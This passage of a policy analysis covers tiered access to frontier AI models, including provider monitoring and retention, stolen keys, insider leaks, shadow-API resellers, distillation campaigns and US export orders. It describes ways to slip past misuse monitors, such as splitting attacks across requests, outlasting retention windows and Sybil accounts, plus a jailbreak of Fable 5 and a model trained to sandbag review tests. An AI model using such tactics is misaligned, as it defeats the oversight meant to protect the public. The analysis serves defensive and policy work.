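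This protects privacy because most conversations leave no record, but it also makes an attack split across several requests harder to reconstruct. Suppose an attacker splits a task into ten requests that all look harmless, so the classifier refers none of them. If the sampling rule saved 5% of requests at random, there would be about a 9% chance that it saved two or more of the ten. OpenAI could raise that chance by sampling riskier accounts more heavily.

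OpenAI already requires this kind of inspection for its most dangerous security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and an approved organisation that has zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use the model.

OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this policy, which it calls Safety Retention, it may keep the conversations its classifiers flag and let staff read them. This is a useful middle step between trusting a customer and closing its account. However, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Although this is fair to honest companies, it gives a dishonest one time to stop before the retention begins.

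The table shows what each arrangement leaves within the provider's reach.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and outputs are | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Generally not stored | Classifier results |
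| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | The customer's cloud account | No conversations; flags go to the customer |
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI for up to 30 days | Logs that may include conversations |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged or sampled records in the customer's storage | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | No conversations, unless the law requires review |
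| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged conversations with OpenAI | Flagged conversations |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

### Can customers check the privacy promise?

When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August, it had not published the technical details, so customers had to take its word that staff could not read their data. It has since published a white paper explaining the design, but customers also need to know that the computers are running that design.

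In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. In remote attestation, the processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of a version auditors have examined, and releases the decryption key only if the two match.

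This could give customers something they can test instead of a promise about employees' behaviour. Tetali presents it as an idea still being explored, though, and lists software updates and appeals among the difficulties. Every update changes the fingerprint, so auditors have to examine the new version before customers can rely on it, even if it urgently fixes a classifier that attackers have learned to evade. Appeals are difficult because an employee who can't read a conversation can't tell whether the classifier misjudged it.

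Attestation also proves only which program ran. A customer could confirm that the approved classifier examined every request and still not know how often it misses an attack.

### What a cloud platform hides

Many businesses reach AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which adds another party between the provider and the user. This arrangement can weaken inspection. An example is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to various companies' models.

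Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, but Bedrock does not yet support that review. When a Bedrock customer keeps data to use Anthropic's strongest models, the data stays with Amazon, so Anthropic's reviewers can't open a flagged conversation to check whether a tester was attacking the hospital or someone else.

Anthropic responded by restricting the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have a data-retention exemption, meaning that Anthropic has agreed not to keep their conversations. Anthropic has already decided that it can accept less inspection of these customers. Any others would be joining on the condition of a review that nobody could carry out.

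Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers that use EFS, which is now in public testing on Bedrock. Amazon will run the automated monitoring, and the data will never leave Amazon's systems. The customer will do the human review, so the arrangement works well for a bank with its own security team and badly for a front company.

A provider's loss of visibility depends on who operates the service as well as on whose computers it uses. Anthropic also sells a version of its own platform through Amazon Web Services and handles the retained data there under its usual controls. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, members of the cyber programme must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use.

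Separate records also make it harder to connect accounts. If an attacker sends part of a task directly to Anthropic, part through Amazon and part through Google, each company may find nothing worth reporting in its own traffic. The companies could share alerts or account details without sharing conversations, but they would need to agree on what to share and how to recognise the same customer under different account numbers.

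### Where inspection ends

All of these systems are limited by how long the provider keeps its records. If it keeps them for 30 days, an attacker who waits five weeks between steps will never have two steps on record at once, unless an earlier step was flagged. Similarly, if someone used the tester's January exploit against another hospital in April, investigators might find that the provider had deleted the conversation in February. A provider could keep a brief summary of high-tier work for longer, such as the name of the flaw, the account and the date, without the full conversation.

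The provider can inspect outputs only while they are on its systems. If the tester emailed the exploit to a friend, the provider would not see the email, but the hospital might find it by monitoring its network, or the police might find it on the friend's computer.

With open-weight models, the provider has no log of use. This gave Hugging Face's staff the confidentiality they needed, but it also hides an extortionist's use from the provider.

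## How does access leak from trusted parties to untrusted ones?

A hosted model's log records which account sent each request, but the person using the account may not be the one the provider approved. When a provider approves a testing firm, people the provider has never checked could also gain access through the firm's passwords, contractors, sister companies or products.

The table sorts the routes by what the outsider abuses.

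| What the outsider abuses | Example | Main control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false identity | An extortionist registers a fake testing firm | Identity and business checks | Good forgeries; real people who lend their names |
| A real party's credentials | A thief uses the hospital's API key | Short-lived keys | Whatever the thief does before the key expires |
| An insider or contractor | A tester lets a friend use an approved account | User limits; background checks | Approved people who share access willingly |
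| A subsidiary or affiliate | A barred company applies through a foreign subsidiary | Ownership rules | Hidden owners; unrelated companies acting as fronts |
| A product built on the model | Strangers use a hospital's chatbot as a free general model | Separate approval for each outside service | Changes made after approval |
| An unauthorised reseller | A website sells access to anybody who pays | A ban on resale | Sellers who replace closed accounts |
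| Copied outputs | A rival laboratory trains its own model on saved answers | A ban on unapproved distillation; detection of bulk copying | Answers bought from somebody else |

Copying outputs is diversion, because someone who receives a copied answer never uses the model. The other routes are access laundering, and outsiders often combine them, for example by buying from a reseller that uses stolen keys and false identities.

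### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

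The rest comes from one unnamed person, who backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report at length. The person had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The forum's members, who hunt for information about unreleased models, combined this access with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where Anthropic hosted Mythos Preview. The person said the group had used the model for tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided security questions, so as not to attract attention. The person also claimed the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

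The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access when Bloomberg saw it. It can't show when the access began or that nobody ever asked for an exploit, and the person had an obvious reason to describe the group as harmless.

In late April, Anthropic had still not confirmed how the group got in or whether it still had access, according to the technology site VKTR. The company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking activity on Mythos models. This fits the person's account, but curious people building websites would not have counted as malicious.

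The group's choice of tasks also shows a gap in inspection, because a monitor that looks for dangerous content will not flag a request for a simple website. To catch the group, somebody had to notice that unauthorized people were using the vendor's access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access to the difference between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's.

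### Counting people instead of organisations

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The incident is weak evidence for Lindner's further inference that China must already have broken in, because the forum had help from someone with legitimate access to the vendor's systems, and a foreign government might not have such help.

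Lindner's point about numbers is much stronger. In the earlier example, a tier of 50 members had about a 5% chance of including a malicious one, but that counts each organisation as a single member. If 3,000 people could use the model and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on their access, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did.

Anthropic's user limits, introduced in October, reduce this risk for each organisation. With the same odds, a firm that fills its 75 places in Red Team Access has about a 7% chance of a leak, and one with 25 people in Specialized Access has about 2.5%. But 40 firms with 75 users each have 3,000 users, so the chance of a leak somewhere in the tier is back to 95%. A provider therefore has to track the total number of people in a tier as well as the number at each firm.

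A developer also has to count its own suppliers among the parties with access. The person in the Mythos incident got access through a company that evaluated Anthropic's models, so a limit on customers' staff would probably not have applied.

### Stolen keys

Outsiders can also gain access without an insider's help. Anthropic describes a group of extortionists, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, who stole customers' AI keys from those customers' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone inspecting the account during that time would have seen a real customer's name.

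If the customer had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, the stolen key would have worked for at most a week. A thief who takes a key at a random point in its life can use it for three and a half days on average. But in another breach in the same report, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. Weekly replacement therefore reduces the number of victims but may not protect the first one. It also fails if the thief is still inside the supplier's systems and can take the next key.

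Anthropic requires members of its two upper tiers to disable all API keys in its developer console. It recommends that the member's software instead prove its identity and receive temporary credentials. This leaves much less for a thief to steal and reuse elsewhere, though an attacker who controls the member's computers can still send requests from them.

A provider that finds a stolen key should suspend it at once, but demoting the key's owner would punish the victim. Demotion makes more sense if the owner ignored the rules for handling keys or knew about the theft and didn't report it.

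### Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns

A lab that wants to copy a model's abilities needs far more answers than it is likely to get with one stolen key. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek wanted the answers for distillation, mainly to improve their own models at reasoning, coding and using software tools. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

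Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which open many accounts and resell the access. One proxy network carried out a Sybil attack, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those that Anthropic banned. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The February figures average roughly 690 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for a business customer. The individual requests looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for a rigorous data analysis with all the reasoning shown. The campaigns were recognizable only because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

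Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a provider gives every existing account its newest model on the first day, accounts that conceal their real users get it too.

Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. But OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts to copy their models, according to Just Security. Those reports make the general pattern more credible, though they don't confirm Anthropic's count for each laboratory.

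### What happened after February

Anthropic responded with new systems to detect coordinated accounts and bulk copying, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

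In September Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

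Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly sending its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That averages under six requests per account per day, fewer than many people send in an hour of ordinary work. A limit on each account's use would have caught this only if it were low enough to annoy almost every honest customer.

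That same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory. The agencies say DeepSeek was copying from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. These errors don't undermine the whole accusation, but they are a reason to treat its details with care.

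The agencies recommend better detection, more intelligence sharing, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. The changed answers could spoil a laboratory's training data without alerting it. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why, and could not appeal. For a hospital's tester who relies on the model to judge whether a flaw is dangerous, this would be worse than a refusal. A provider should use hidden changes only when it has strong evidence against a whole network of accounts.

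### Why the favoured entrance becomes the weakest

Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

Programmes for students and new businesses exist to make entry easier. A student has no company registration, and a new business has no past customers to vouch for it, so the provider has to accept weaker evidence. It may also offer discounts or free credits.

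An outsider can choose which entrance to use. Suppose it costs 1,000 to pass as an established business and 20 to pass as a student, and both get the same access. The outsider will pay 20, and the provider gains nothing by making the business check stricter. In general, the cost of getting in is:

cost of entry = the smallest cost of faking any path that leads to the access

If the student programme also includes credits that can be resold for 100, each outsider who poses as a student makes a profit of 80. The programme then attracts fraudsters who would never have paid to use the model themselves.

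A provider can fix this by strengthening the check or reducing access. Stronger checks will exclude some of the people the programme was meant to help, so reducing access is often better. Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for scientists, for example, kept the usual filters for biologists. A student programme could offer a cheap general model with full model safeguards and a modest usage limit, and send anyone who wants more through the ordinary check.

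The contractor in the Mythos incident had also gained access through a special path. Evaluators need access to a model before its release so they can test it, which can make them some of a provider's most privileged users. Their employers' controls should therefore be at least as strict as those of the customers who receive the model later.

### What buyers get from a shadow API

Proxy services also sell to the public. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, including in places where the developers don't offer it. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects whose published code used a language model's API, and 21 of them (23%) called at least one shadow API. They then searched for other code that used the same addresses and eventually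 found 17 services in 187 papers.

The 23% figure comes from academic projects at two conferences, so it can't be applied to businesses or criminals, but it shows that unofficial access is common among people with no apparent wish to cause harm. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where they could not easily buy official access.

These buyers often got something different from what they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight models on three popular services and compared the answers with known fingerprints of many models. Of the 24 pairings of service and model, 11 failed the identity test. In four of these, the answers looked most like those of a small open-weight model from another developer. For example, two services that advertised GPT-5 appeared to supply GLM-4-9B.

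The researchers tested the fingerprint method on endpoints whose models they knew, and it wrongly flagged only 3% of honest ones, so fewer than one of the 24 combinations should have failed by chance. But four other failures don't look like fraud, because the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family, which would usually cost the reseller more.

Passing the identity test did not guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched every time. The resellers may have changed its settings or cut its answers short, but the study could not establish the cause.

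The number of resellers is a poor measure of how much access has leaked, because some of them sell a different model under a well-known model's name. A serious attacker can test several sellers and keep using one that works. Safety researchers who access a model through a reseller may unknowingly measure how often a different model refuses harmful requests. On one set of harmful prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared safer when accessed through the resellers than through Google.

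### Why a ban on resale is hard to enforce

Providers' terms forbid customers from reselling API keys. But individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the end of the study. A provider can ban the accounts behind such a service, but it may not be able to identify anyone to sue.

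Some resellers charge as little as 10% of the official price for Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. A seller that paid Anthropic in full would lose money at these prices. Resellers can charge so little because they use stolen credentials, supply cheaper models under false names, and sell customers' prompts and answers as training data. An honest buyer can therefore treat a very low price as a warning sign.

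ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a proxy market that operates openly on shopping and messaging sites and is much larger than a few laboratories' operations. It argues that American coverage is wrong to treat proxies as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories designed for copying models. Anthropic's evidence partly supports this argument, because the network with 20,000 accounts also served unrelated customers. If ChinaTalk is right, action against a handful of laboratories would leave most of the market in place.

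### Products built on the model

Resellers can get access without opening an account with the AI company. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found that some resellers route requests through poorly protected customer-support bots. The business that built the bot pays for these requests, and the AI company sees them as traffic from an approved customer.

For its cyber tiers, Anthropic limits this risk by requiring separate approval for each outside service. Its rules depend on how far the end customer can steer the model:

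- A member may run a managed service that gives customers only finished work, as the testing firm does for the hospital.
- A member may build a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, provided data retention is on.
- Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

An officer of the company has to sign off on each managed service or product. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

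These rules have the right focus, because a customer who can write prompts has almost the same power as a member. But Anthropic approves the service, not each client. An extortionist who posed as the hospital could try to hire an honest testing firm, and the main obstacle would be the firm's check on who ordered the test. Approval is also based on the product as it was on the day of the application. A later feature that lets users write their own prompts could turn a narrow scanner into general access to the model, so a provider needs to ask about changes and test products again.

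Users who want Anthropic's Defense or Red Team Access on another company's platform get a link from that platform and then apply to Anthropic. The platform therefore doesn't have to decide whom to trust, and Anthropic knows who the users are. OpenAI's ban on using Daybreak in customer-facing workflows is simpler to enforce, but it would also block harmless defensive products.

### Subsidiaries and affiliates

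In September 2025 Anthropic restricted sales to subsidiaries that could pass its models on to places it doesn't serve, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Anthropic now refuses commercial access to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, much as BIS's suspended 50% rule would restrict the affiliates of companies on the Entity List.

Such a rule works best on established companies, which publish their ownership and have something to lose by lying. It would not have caught the accounts that Moonshot allegedly used, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan and came from a proxy network. Okta, which sells identity software, reports that the unofficial market was still thriving after Anthropic's restriction.

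Access can also leak between companies in the same group. In Anthropic's cyber programme, approval for one of a customer's organisations does not carry over to its others, so a bank's approved security team can't extend its access to a sister company. This rule helps prevent honest mistakes about who is covered, but it does less to stop an approved employee who also works for the sister company from using the same account for both.

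### Copied outputs and the dispute over distillation

A laboratory can distil a model without its own account by buying other users' conversations with it. Anthropic says some proxy operators save their customers' conversations with Claude, often without permission, and sell them. A provider's terms can forbid customers to train a rival model on the answers, but those terms don't bind a third party who later buys the transcripts.

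Critics dispute that distillation is theft. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. Fudan University points out that two early research models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. It accuses American companies of double standards, noting that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly pirated. It also argues that distillation can't explain the original designs that make Chinese models cheap to run.

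American companies are also divided. In July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

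These are good arguments against banning distillation in general, but they don't justify using false identities or stolen payment cards. An outsider who reaches a restricted model that way has laundered access, even if the training that follows is legal. A provider can therefore enforce its entry checks without waiting for courts to decide who may train on a model's answers.

The upper tiers seem to have avoided this kind of copying so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and the campaigns it described in September targeted models that anyone could buy. Bulk copying is hard to hide in a small group of known members.

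Dangerous abilities may leak even when someone copies only a model available to the lowest tier. In its own research, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model, or training another model on its outputs, could help the second model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to the copy. If other researchers confirm this, a laboratory could copy a widely available model and publish the copy's weights, and an extortionist could download them without going through any of the tiers.

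## Who decides which organisations are trusted?

Until June 2026, the AI companies themselves decided which organisations to trust. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, some of them outside the United States, and OpenAI ran its own programme. Since then the US government has also taken part, usually by agreement with the companies, but once through an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

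### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

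A developer that takes part can ask officials whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no time limit on the trusted-partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Several news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

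The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help a small hospital that would not have met Anthropic's original standard for Glasswing.

The order describes the process as voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who don't take part might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a much stronger reason to cooperate.

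### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected users. Days later, on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter's main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

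Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not check its customers' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says they used it to find software flaws and produce code that demonstrated exploits. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak.

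Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

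Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest defence in July. He told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may have had evidence they could not share, but on the public evidence, this jailbreak gave an attacker little that other models didn't.

The order was also poorly matched to the problem, because it restricted only foreigners and a jailbreak works just as well for an American extortionist. A provider can obey such an order without cutting off everybody only if it knows its customers' nationalities. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information. Stricter identity checks would therefore make a future order less disruptive, but would also make it easier for a government to exclude people for their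 nationality instead of their conduct.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer model safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned while Fable 5 remained unavailable because the government knew who would be using it.

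OpenAI limited access to its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same day. It had planned an open launch, but at the administration's request it began with about 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI called this temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

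The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. A Commerce Department centre tested the model safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

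Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm isn't neutral, since its lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, but the complaint is fair because a company in Anthropic's position needs to know what would count as a breach.

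### Is using a model remotely an export?

If Anthropic posted a disk with Fable 5's weights to Canada, that would be an export in the ordinary sense. A customer in Canada who asks the model a question receives an answer, but no weights, source code or design. American law also recognises a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the model in this sense.

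BIS's own past statements support that doubt. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it didn't treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown reviewed them in June for *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

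The government's best reply is that a rival laboratory could use distillation, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. Access may then eventually pass on much of what makes Claude valuable, as Anthropic has warned. The Harvard essay answers by comparing Claude to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make every use of it a release.

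The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in every country.

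Commerce had a stronger case for applying its order to some of Anthropic's own employees. The Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign engineer direct access to the weights probably releases the technology, which would justify a much narrower order.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote, and the firm takes it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. BIS's November rule on data centres does not depend on that power, because it requires a licence for shipping the chips rather than for using them from abroad.

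### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that no export classification covered models hosted in the cloud.

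Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never decided whether remote use is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again. A company that receives the next letter may have to comply within hours, long before a judge could hear the case. Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider doing the same. That is sensible advice for each company, but it makes a court less likely to rule on the government's powers.

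Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. It has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said the law did not require them to. Lutnick restricted two models worldwide with less review than it takes to add one foreign company to the Entity List, which requires a vote of several departments.

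### The framework that outsiders cannot read

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would now decide which organisations got new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that future launches through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit approval for each partner. One of its sources linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

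Officials finished the framework required by the June order in August. They showed it to selected companies but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, officials would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. These precautions make sense because a government office holding unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies.

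The rules for choosing trusted partners are the least clear part of tiered access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. A hospital that wants to join can't prepare an application if it doesn't know what the government is looking for. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes what it wants from applicants for Red Team Access.

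Secrecy about the framework also favours the companies that previewed it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Keeping the hacking tests classified makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

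The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. By then Anthropic had opened its three security tiers. The table shows who makes each decision, as far as the companies and the government have disclosed it.

| Access in December 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access and Red Team Access | Anthropic |
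| Anthropic Specialized Access | Anthropic, after reviewing each application with the US government |
| Anthropic's biology programme | Anthropic, under a scheme it developed with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI |
| Early access to a covered frontier model | The developer and the US government together, under the unpublished framework |

Government control therefore looks narrower than CNBC's sources predicted. Companies announce their own decisions on most applicants, and officials take part mostly in decisions about the highest access tiers and before a model's release. But the table can't show informal pressure. Anthropic says it reviews Specialized Access applications "with" the government, which leaves unclear who prevails if they disagree. Its description of the biology programme as a partnership is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify whether officials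 look at individual laboratories.

### What allied governments got

Before June, allies got access by dealing directly with the companies. Anthropic had admitted NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency to Glasswing, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The June order made no exception for allies, so they lost tools they had been using for cyber defence when Anthropic shut down its models. The partial return helped them little, because Mythos 5 came back only for organisations based in the United States. They were excluded for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as were the Korean chip makers that lost Validated End-User status after passing every review.

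Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. An ally that has built its defences around an American model now has to plan for losing it at short notice. It can keep a second supplier or an open-weight model in reserve, though the backup may be weaker.

The August framework did not clarify whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and Axios could not find out. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Conner raises the possibility that the framework stops American companies from sharing some models with foreign governments at all.

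It has not stopped all such sharing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But letting a few British evaluators test a model is very different from letting British hospitals use it to protect their networks, and an ally could have the first kind of access without the second.

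### The case for letting companies choose

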